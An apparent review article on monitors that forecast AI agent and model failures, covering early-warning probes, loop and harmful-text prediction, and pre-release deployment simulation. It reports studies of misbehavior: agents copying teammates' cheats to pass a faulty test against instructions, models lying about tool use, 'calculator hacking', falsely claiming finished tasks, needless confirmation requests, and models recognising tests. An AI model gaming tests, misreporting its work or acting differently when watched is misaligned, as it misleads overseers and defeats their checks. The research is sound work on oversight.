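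Task difficulty may also explain the early success of the probes in *Doomed from the Start*. Ruan and colleagues tested the probes on unseen tasks, so the probes could not have memorized which tasks usually fail. But the activations also reflect the task description, from which a probe might estimate how hard a new task is. The behavior-only monitor had no information about the task, which could be why it lagged in the first round. Ruan and colleagues ran each task four or eight times, so they could check this explanation by calculating the AUROC within tasks.

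Testing monitors at a set percentage of the run can also make them look better than they are, because nobody knows during a run when it is a quarter finished. If a monitor counts steps, its count at the 25% mark indirectly reveals the run's final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63 for the rebuilt monitor at the 25% mark and 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

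### How accurate a monitor has to be

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied how accurate a monitor must be to be worth using. They replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget and counted how many tasks the agent solved. Stopping a run after five turns frees its remaining tokens for another attempt, but stopping a run that would have succeeded loses the solution and the tokens already used on it. They simulated monitors of different accuracy and compared them with a policy that never stopped a run but chose carefully which task to attempt next.

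Adding a monitor to this policy helped only when the monitor's AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. These thresholds apply to one benchmark. In another set of runs, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

Choosing tasks well made a much larger difference. With 2 million tokens, an agent that worked through 500 tasks in rotation solved 53 on average. When the researchers used another model's success rates to decide which tasks to attempt first, it solved 162. When they used the agent's own true success rate on every task, it solved 173. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of planning the order, because it used the average number of tokens each task took, which an operator wouldn't know in advance.

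The high threshold is consistent with the token savings in *Doomed from the Start*. Ruan and colleagues counted the tokens saved by stopping runs, but did not test whether spending those tokens on new attempts would solve more tasks. If most of the stopped runs were attempts at hard tasks, an operator might have saved even more tokens by not starting them.

### When signals from the run are stronger

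Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that warning signs strengthen as a run continues. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. A warning at turn ten can still be useful if the run would otherwise last 80 turns.

Signals are also stronger for weaker agents. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC tended to fall as ability rose, from 0.83 for the weakest model to below 0.50 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so greater ability may not be the cause. Still, results from small models, including the probes on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, may not hold for strong ones.

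Developers can also train a monitor on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe a system called FailFast–RestartSmart whose training includes such pairs. It raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, then restarts runs that look unpromising. It reduced token use by 15% to 20% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. But training on these pairs doesn't make the early steps much more informative. A monitor that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained this way reached only 0.55 after five turns.

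A predictor that measures only task difficulty can still be useful before a run starts. The router firm could use one to send difficult requests straight to its staff or to a stronger model, and to predict roughly how many of the day's requests the agent will fail to resolve. But it couldn't use the score to decide which of two attempts at the same request to stop.

### The harm of stopping runs

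A false alarm does more damage when software stops the run than when a person reviews it. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an earlier study by Vasudev and others found that a monitor with strong results on recorded runs could make an agent solve fewer tasks, because its interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' own replay, a method that stopped runs without planning which tasks to attempt solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than planning did, and did no better than taking the tasks in rotation.

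One cause of wrong stops is labeling every step of a failed run as a failure. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, instead labeled a run as failing only from the first serious error that the agent never corrected. They used a language model to find these errors in 2,183 runs by web agents. In a sample of 150 failed runs, the model placed the error within one step of the human label 80% of the time. At an alarm threshold of 0.5 risk, monitors trained on final outcomes stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, while the same monitors trained on the new labels stopped about 28%.

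Part of this improvement is automatic, because the new labels mark fewer steps as failing, which lowers the monitor's risk estimates everywhere, so they cross 0.5 less often. It is more informative to fix the share of successful runs that the monitor wrongly stops and measure how many failing runs it catches. When Pan and colleagues allowed it to stop 20% of successful runs, it caught about 44% of failing ones. If half of 100 runs were going to fail, it would stop about 22 of those and 10 of the others, and the ratio would be worse if failures were rarer. A detection counted only if it came at or after the first uncorrected error, so these monitors detect errors that have already happened and give advance notice only of the run's final result.

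Responding to a warning without stopping the run gives the agent a chance to recover. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used simple rules to flag repeated actions, unproductive searches and tool errors in 165 runs by a team of three agents. Of the 67 runs that failed to produce a usable answer, 56 had a warning, and on average 58% of their tokens came after it, which suggests that acting on warnings could save many tokens. But the paper's counts imply that 27 of the 98 runs that did produce a usable answer had warnings too, a false-alarm rate of 28%. In one of these, an agent's program failed three times, yet the final answer was well supported by the retrieved sources. The researchers recommend responding to a warning by changing the search strategy or asking for better evidence, and advise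 against stopping automatically.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested whether agents could recover from misleading search results. A simple model predicted failure from the first search alone, with an AUROC of 0.80 for one agent and 0.85 for another. In many of the runs every result was misleading, so the predictor could do well by spotting bad results. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39 out of 100 on the questions when only the early results were misleading, compared with 45 when all results were accurate and 5 when all were misleading. A monitor that stopped every run after a bad first search would therefore stop many that could still recover.

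### Misconduct that spreads between agents

All of these monitors predict task failure rather than misconduct, and an agent can succeed at its task while breaking rules. Huang and colleagues checked 359 customer service runs from τ²-Bench against five rules for using the shop's tools, such as sending refunds only to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. They found violations in 21 of the 265 runs labeled as successes in the benchmark. A monitor trained on those labels would learn to classify the 21 runs as successes despite the violations.

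Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied misconduct itself and found a strong predictor of it outside the agent. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

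When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code and whether it was accepted or rejected. When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Part of the rise above 7% came from the instructions. Teams were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and this sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats that agents saw and kept everything else the same. Seeing a single one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

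Detecting one agent's cheat can warn an operator before a teammate cheats, because the cheat is in the record before the teammate reads it. Cheats are also fairly easy to detect. An AI reviewer that read the submitted code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although Vaid does not report how often it would reject honest work. Because the experiments controlled what each agent saw, they show that the record causes cheating. Few of the other indicators have such causal evidence.

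The warning was less precise in larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, so an alarm for every such agent would be right less than half the time. Among the rest, 2% cheated. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

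Rejecting cheats was not enough to stop them from spreading. The reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw one in the record went on to cheat, because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. Messages from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no message, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one message that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two messages. The cheats in those runs had no label in the record. When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a message, so the operator has to act before an automatic check approves the first cheat.

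The effect can also carry over to an agent's next task. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new session removed most of the difference.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and real projects may tempt agents to cheat less often. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore help an operator predict where cheating will spread, but are much less useful for predicting which agent will start it.

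## Warning before a failure begins within a response

An operator can have several steps to react during an agent's run, but only software is fast enough to react within a single response. Researchers usually score single-response monitors on how well they recognize failing responses, which doesn't measure whether the alarm came before the failure. In November 2026, De Negri and colleagues released PREWARN, a protocol that measures this timing directly.

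### How PREWARN scores an alarm

PREWARN needs a monitor that scores every token, and a set of responses in which someone has marked where each failure begins. It has three steps.

1. Set the threshold. The researchers choose a false-alarm budget, such as 5%. They then lower the alarm threshold as far as they can without raising alarms in more than 5% of the healthy responses in a separate validation set.
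2. Run the monitor on new responses with that threshold fixed.
3. Measure the distance between the first alarm in each failing response and the onset.

One measure is the share of flagged failures in which the first alarm comes before the onset. PREWARN compares this share with the share for alarms placed at random tokens, some of which come early by chance. Another measure is *warning coverage*, the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flags.

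### A test on repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues tested the protocol on loops, in which a model repeats a pattern until it reaches its length limit. Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. The prompts covered mathematics, code, instruction following and medical reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled which of the responses that hit the limit were loops and quoted the text where the repeated pattern first appeared. Reviewers checked its labels in the test sets by hand. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops, depending on the model, and accepted the marked starting point in 74% to 92% of the confirmed loops.

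The main monitors were linear probes. The researchers trained them to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop began, so that they would respond to early signs of it. A *frozen* probe reads the model's ordinary activations. An *adapted* probe adds small trained changes to the model's layers that make the signal easier to read, but this requires running those layers a second time.

The researchers compared the probes with six baselines that need no training. One uses only the length of the response, three measure repetition in the text, and two track the model's confidence in its next token.

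### Equal AUROC, different timing

The AUROC here compares responses by their highest score, wherever it occurs. For example, three monitors might each score every token of a healthy response 0.1 and raise an alarm at 0.5. In a response that starts to loop at token 1,000, each monitor's score jumps to 0.9 at a different token.

| Monitor | First alarm | Timing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Token 800 | Warning, 200 tokens before the onset | 1 |
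| B | Token 995 | Warning, 5 tokens before the onset | 1 |
| C | Token 3,000 | Detection, 2,000 tokens after the onset | 1 |

If each monitor's score peaks at 0.9 on every looping response and at 0.1 on every healthy one, all three monitors correctly rank the looping responses above the healthy ones. But monitor A warns early enough for software to prevent the loop, while monitor C warns only after the model has written 2,000 useless tokens.

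De Negri and colleagues made a similar comparison with real probes by rearranging the scores within each response, which left the highest score and therefore the AUROC unchanged. When they shuffled the scores at random, 95% to 96% of first alarms came before the onset, compared with 1% to 2% when they kept only the highest score.

The length rule, an extreme case, raises an alarm only when a response reaches the 4,096-token limit. Every loop in the study reaches that limit, partly because the researchers counted responses that looped and then stopped as healthy. Since at most 0.2% of healthy responses also reach it, the rule has an AUROC of about 0.999 in all three models. But the alarm always comes too late to be a warning, because the loop has already used up the remaining tokens.

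On Apertus, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but its warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. An operator who chose a layer by AUROC could easily pick one that gives little warning. The same problem occurs in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite a hospital model for predicting sepsis that had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions but only 0.47 on those it made before doctors first responded to a suspected infection.

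### How early the probes warned

With a 5% budget, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before onset in Apertus and Llama. In Mistral it came 44 to 108 tokens after onset, although the probes detected 99% of the loops. The table shows the frozen probe's results.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that loop | 3.2% | 7.8% | 8.6% |
| First alarm before the onset, 5% budget | 66% | 59% | 26% |
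| The same for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm, 1% budget | 38 tokens after | 250 tokens after | 300 tokens after |
| Median first alarm, 5% budget | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
| Median first alarm, 10% budget | 253 tokens before | 368 tokens before | 57 tokens after |

The lead time depends heavily on the budget. At a 1% budget, the typical alarm in all three models was a detection. Adapting the probes more than doubled their warning coverage at 5% but barely raised the share of loops with an early alarm, because many of the extra flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm. No baseline warned much more often than random alarms. Text starts to repeat only after the first cycle of a loop, and the model's confidence rises only when it begins to copy that cycle.

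In 1,000 Apertus responses, about 32 would loop. At the 5% budget, the frozen probe would warn of 21 of these loops before they began and raise about 54 false alarms. On programming and medical prompts from sources absent from the training data, the share of loops with an early alarm fell to 46% in Apertus, 20% in Llama and 12% in Mistral.

Some of the apparent warning may come from response length. In Apertus and Llama, most healthy responses have ended by the time a loop typically begins, so an alarm raised at a fixed point, such as token 2,000, might also precede some loops. The baselines don't include such a rule. The adapted probes on Apertus probably respond to more than length, because they flagged more tokens long before a loop than at any of the first 2,048 positions in healthy responses. In Llama, flagging in long healthy responses reached the same level as long before a loop.

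In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) reported much longer lead times in models that write out their reasoning. Their monitor scores each sentence from the model's activations and keeps a running total of how far the scores exceed a normal level. It caught 64% to 76% of loops before the text began to repeat, with an average lead of 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. But it also raised alarms in 24% to 34% of responses that did not loop. If 3% of responses looped, a monitor that caught 75% of them with a 30% false-alarm rate would raise about 13 false alarms for each correct one.

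Duan and colleagues report a longer lead partly because they date the onset later. They count from the first repeated text, while De Negri and colleagues count from the first appearance of the pattern that later repeats. Duan and colleagues also found that a model stuck on a problem often retries the same idea in new words, with sentences that start with "But" or "Wait", before it repeats itself exactly, which is a reason to expect some warning.

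### Forecasting harmful content

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, tried to forecast harmful text while a model is still writing. To train their monitor, StreamGuard, they took partial responses and had four other models write four continuations of each. A safety classifier scored the 16 completed responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful), and StreamGuard learned to predict the average:

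expected harm = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₆)/16.

If 12 of 16 continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the expected harm is 0.75. A partial response such as "To build a bomb, first you must" can therefore get a high score before it contains any instructions.

The largest StreamGuard model flagged 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses on time and 2.5% late, and missed the other 4.9%. A comparable monitor that looks for the point where a response becomes unsafe flagged 89.9% on time. The test data mark the sentence where harm begins but not the token, so an alarm counts as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. An alarm halfway through the sentence therefore counts the same as one before it.

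In 91% of the responses, the unsafe sentence is the first sentence, so there is almost no earlier text in which to give a warning. The user's request may also reveal most of the risk before the model writes anything. Researchers could test whether StreamGuard uses signs in the response itself by comparing harmful and harmless responses to the same request.

When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the most harmful continuation instead of the average, on-time alarms rose to 95.1%, but false alarms on a separate set of harmless responses also rose, from 4.5% to 6.8%.

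### The shortest possible delay

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, asks how soon a monitor can detect a hallucination (a claim that the source material does not support) after it begins. The delay depends on how much evidence each token provides. If a measurement *x* has probability *p*₁(*x*) in hallucinated text and *p*₀(*x*) in accurate text, its evidence for a hallucination is log(*p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*)). A standard method, CUSUM, adds up this evidence token by token, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

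For a detector that averages one false alarm per 100 accurate tokens, the evidence has to favor a hallucination by roughly 100 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, that is ln 100, or about 4.6. Itkin estimates that each hallucinated token adds 3.5 on average, using 33 measurements of the text and of the model's token probabilities. The shortest possible average delay is therefore about

ln 100 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens.

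This limit is approximate and applies only to these measurements. A different estimate of the evidence gives 1.6 tokens, and a monitor that reads activations could have a lower limit.

Real detectors were far slower on 2,700 responses in which people had marked the hallucinations. The fastest caught only 24% of onsets, and took an average of 11.5 tokens to catch those. Hallucinated passages average about 11 tokens, so readers would often have seen the whole passage before the alarm. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which captures less than a quarter of the evidence in the measurements.

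One false alarm per 100 tokens is also far too many for most uses. Responses average about 120 tokens, so an accurate response would set off about 1.2 false alarms on average. Allowing only one false alarm per 100 responses, or 12,000 tokens, raises the theoretical limit to just 2.7 tokens (ln 12,000 / 3.5), but real detectors would probably miss even more onsets.

Itkin's theory can't be used to estimate lead time because it assumes that measurements of accurate text look the same however close the next hallucination is. Under that assumption, an alarm before the hallucination starts could only be luck, so the evaluation counts it as a miss.

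### What counts as early

Other work on harmful content defines early detection in still other ways. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduced the test data for StreamGuard, counts a hit when the first flag falls inside the marked sentence. This happened in nearly 86% of responses. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that its monitor caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its monitor needed only the first 18% of a response on average. An alarm can meet either of these last two standards after the harm has begun. PrefixGuard, the monitor for agent runs, measures lead time from the end of the run.

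| Work | What it credits | How it treats an alarm 10 tokens before the onset |
|---|---|---|
| De Negri and colleagues | A first alarm before the onset | As a warning |
| Kavumba and colleagues | An alarm by the end of the first unsafe sentence | As on time, like an alarm within the sentence |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | A first flag inside the first unsafe sentence | Reports it separately, without credit |
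| Itkin | A short delay after the onset | As a miss |

### From loops to harmful behavior

The loop experiments show that a model's activations can contain signs of a failure before the text does, but this is weak evidence that harmful responses have similar signs. Loops begin well into a response, at a median of about token 820 in Apertus and 1,140 in Llama, and the model is often visibly stuck beforehand. A model that explains how to make a weapon may be working normally after accepting the request, with no gradual decline to measure. Even for loops, the probes gave little warning in Mistral.

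The onset of harm is also harder to mark. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) tested a monitor on the same 813 unsafe responses. With false alarms capped at 5%, its median alarm came five tokens after the marked onset. But the data mark only the sentence where harm begins, and Kavumba and colleagues point out that these sentences typically begin with neutral words. An alarm five tokens in may therefore precede the first harmful word, and it would count as a warning if the onset were defined as that word.

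The monitor's median peak score was 0.002 before the unsafe passage and 0.984 after it began. Zibakhsh and colleagues had trained the monitor to treat everything before the onset as safe, so the low early scores don't show that harm comes without warning. A better test would use responses that stay harmless for several hundred tokens before they turn harmful, and would train probes to respond before the onset, as De Negri and colleagues did. Several reviewers would need to mark each onset to show how much the lead times depend on the reviewers' judgment.

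Fast detection may be enough for both kinds of failure. At the 1% budget, the frozen probe on Apertus typically raised its alarm 38 tokens into a loop that would have lasted about 3,300, so stopping there would avoid almost 99% of the wasted tokens. For harmful text, an operator can hold back the latest 20 tokens so that software can stop the response before the user sees them. This barely noticeable delay would give the monitor of Zibakhsh and colleagues enough time in most of the cases it catches, but it would not help with the 16% of unsafe responses that the monitor never flagged at the 5% budget.

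## Forecasting failure rates across a deployment

A company with millions of users also needs to know how many failures to expect next month. To estimate this, it must forecast the failure rate, usually given per 100,000 conversations or replies. The rate can change when the company releases a new model or when people start using the same model for different things.

### How usage alone can break a tolerance

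Suppose people use a chatbot for coding in 95% of conversations and for emotional support in 5%. The model fails in 1 of every 100,000 coding conversations and 50 of every 100,000 support conversations. Its developer tolerates 5 failures per 100,000 overall. The overall rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of use:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45 per 100,000.

If support grows to 15% of use, the rate becomes

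0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 50 = 8.35 per 100,000.

The model handles each kind of conversation as well as before, but it is now outside its behavioral envelope. The same effect can hide an improvement. If a new model halved both failure rates while support grew to 15%, the overall rate would still rise from the original 3.45 to about 4.2, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the new model was worse.

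In this example, the overall rate passes 5 when support reaches 8.2% of use. The share of support conversations is therefore a leading indicator that is far easier to measure than the failure rate. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would measure an 8% share to within about half a percentage point, but at the tolerated rate it would contain any failures only about 40% of the time. If the share started at 5% and grew by one point a month, the developer would have about three months to prepare. The forecast works only if the failure rate within each kind of conversation stays the same, and later support users may have milder or more serious problems than the first ones.

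### How much usage changes

Real shifts in usage can be almost this large. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares the first and last ten days of its data from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot. Simple lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. If the share of emotional support grew similarly, from 5% to 10%, the failure rate in the example would rise to 5.9 and exceed the tolerance.

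Trends in one product may not hold in another. In the same comparison, gathering information rose from 12.7% to 19.2% of tasks in Bing Copilot but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with the models behind ChatGPT.

Usage can also change along with the model. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) finds that conversations with GPT-4o were less often about programming than those with GPT-3.5 (down 52%), and more often about health (up 33%), mental health (up 19%) and roleplay (up 186%). GPT-4o came out later, so some of the difference may be due to time rather than the model.

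*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes a similar move toward personal and reflective topics among Australian users in WildChat. It also finds that requests for advice and reflection lead to longer conversations than tasks such as translation, which average 1.35 turns. In the Assistant Axis experiments, therapy-like conversations were among those where models drifted furthest from their usual character. A developer whose users move toward personal topics may therefore see longer conversations and more drift.

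### Simulating a deployment before release

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a way to estimate a new model's failure rates from conversations with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, called Deployment Simulation, in five steps:

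1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for types of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a grader, another language model with fixed instructions, check each reply for every known type of misbehavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
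5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare the rates.

If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated replies for harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. This is a forecast of what the grader will flag, so a consistent grading mistake would affect both the forecast and the outcome, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business customers, developers using the API and conversations with attached files, so the measured rates may not apply to those uses.

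Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test, and recognizing one could change its behavior. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### How accurate the GPT-5.4 forecasts were

The main trial covered GPT-5.4 Thinking and 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate and help with violent crime. The other nine included forms of dishonesty, such as making up a tool's results.

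The researchers filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. On April 20, after the release but before looking at the outcomes, they filed new forecasts from an improved simulation. These final forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

OpenAI measures error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5 times. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times across GPT-5.4 and earlier models. The table shows six of the GPT-5.4 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error from assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rate as its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

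| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 actual rate | Forecast error | Error from assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
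| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but across all 20 categories it was hardly better than assuming no change. The published rates imply a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both methods. By the researchers' own scoring rule, the simulation did better in 11 categories but had no overall advantage.

Deployment Simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable categories. Nobody knows before release which categories will change, so a developer can't choose the better method for each one.

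OpenAI's usual test for harmful content uses difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than estimates based on that test in six of nine categories. The count was eight of nine before the researchers corrected an error that had made the usual test look worse. Over three releases, the simulation also predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, while the usual test predicted seven.

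We can also use the published rates for those three releases to test the simulation as a warning system. They cover nine categories of harmful content per release, or 27 cases. Suppose OpenAI had raised an alarm whenever a category's simulated rate rose by at least 50% from one model to the next. Eight of the actual rates rose that much after release, and the alarm would have caught five of them. It would have gone off in only one of the other 19 cases, for graphic violence in GPT-5.1, where the actual rate rose by 47%.

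This result is promising, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but it comes from few cases. The researchers produced the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 estimates after those models were released. Two of the five correct alarms were for extremism, with simulated rates near 1 per 100,000, so those two alarms probably depended on a few replies.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation is unrealistic or because users have changed. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from GPT-5.4's own users. Differences between those results and the actual rates had to come mainly from the simulation. Comparing simulations on old and new conversations showed the effect of changing usage.

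Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because developers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the trial covered only a short gap, between old conversations that ended in January 2026 and new ones that took place in March.

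Failure rates also varied within a single deployment, and in the typical category this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during those periods, so changes in usage were not the only possible cause. The researchers suggest forecasting from the most recent conversations, which would reduce the effect of gradual changes in usage.

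### A misbehavior nobody was looking for

*Calculator hacking* first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The automated search for new misbehavior found it in a simulation run afterwards, so OpenAI could have discovered it before the release. The earlier conversations did not need to contain any examples, because the new model produced the behavior in its own replies.

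The researchers knew of only one significant new misbehavior in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so finding it is the only evidence that their search works. After GPT-5.4's release, they searched real conversations with it and found no new types of misbehavior. They conclude that no new type occurred more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies, but they assume that the search finds every type that appears at least ten times in the sample.

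A behavior's rate could still be hard to forecast after the behavior had been found once. Calculator hacking had the largest forecast error of any GPT-5.4 category. Its rate was predicted to fall but more than tripled.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI continued to use the method in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), which forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content about 40% more often than GPT-5.5 and disallowed mental health responses about 40% less often. OpenAI compared two simulations, rather than a simulation with real use, to cancel out errors that affect both models.

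When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own users' conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. This tests the simulation's realism, so it doesn't include errors from changing usage. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but couldn't check them fairly because it had since changed the simulation. To learn whether its forecasts are reliable, a developer has to keep running the old version of the measurement until the results are in.

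### The test with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI don't have access to its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, could be used instead. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, graded the replies in 19 categories, and compared the failure rates with those in actual use.

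Ninety-five percent of these forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. In the main study's comparison of three models, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts made with WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would have the higher failure rate, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside researcher could use WildChat to tell roughly which failures are common and which are rare, but often couldn't tell whether a new model was an improvement.

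The WildChat conversations were two to three years old, yet error rose only modestly, which suggests that many ordinary chat failures don't depend heavily on exactly what people ask in a given year. On these conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in actual use.

In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains few agent conversations, and about two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages. A public dataset of long agent sessions would probably improve these forecasts more than another collection of short chats.

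### Failures too rare for the sample

Simulation can measure only failures that appear in the sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would occur about ten times daily. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

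In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will respond to it with the unwanted behavior. One safe reply to a dangerous question doesn't mean that every reply would be safe, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. When the unwanted behavior is producing a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate the elicitation probability from the model's token probabilities, so they can measure a chance of one in a billion without generating a billion replies.

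Small probabilities can add up to a large risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

Often, though, a few queries are much more dangerous than the rest, and a small sample is unlikely to include the worst of them. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. *Q*(1,000), for example, marks the most dangerous 0.1% of queries. Jones and colleagues find that it tends to follow a power law:

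−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* are positive numbers fitted to the sample. To fit them, the researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). The formula then becomes a straight line, with the score rising by the same amount each time *n* grows tenfold. They fit the line to the ten most dangerous queries in the sample and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

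In this example, every tenfold increase in *n* halves −log *Q*(*n*). The developer measures the first two rows in a sample of 1,000 queries and forecasts the other two.

| Number of queries, *n* | −log₁₀ *Q*(*n*) | *Q*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 |

Even the most dangerous queries in the sample of 1,000 would almost never produce a harmful reply, so an ordinary test would probably find no harmful replies. Among 100,000 queries, however, the developer should expect at least one for which about a tenth of the model's replies are harmful.

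### How well the extrapolation worked

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 queries for each substance. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against much larger sets, some about a thousand times the size of the sample. They compared the results with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

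The table gives the average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale to factors.

| Forecast | Error from the ten highest scores | Error from a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | About 50× | About 250× |
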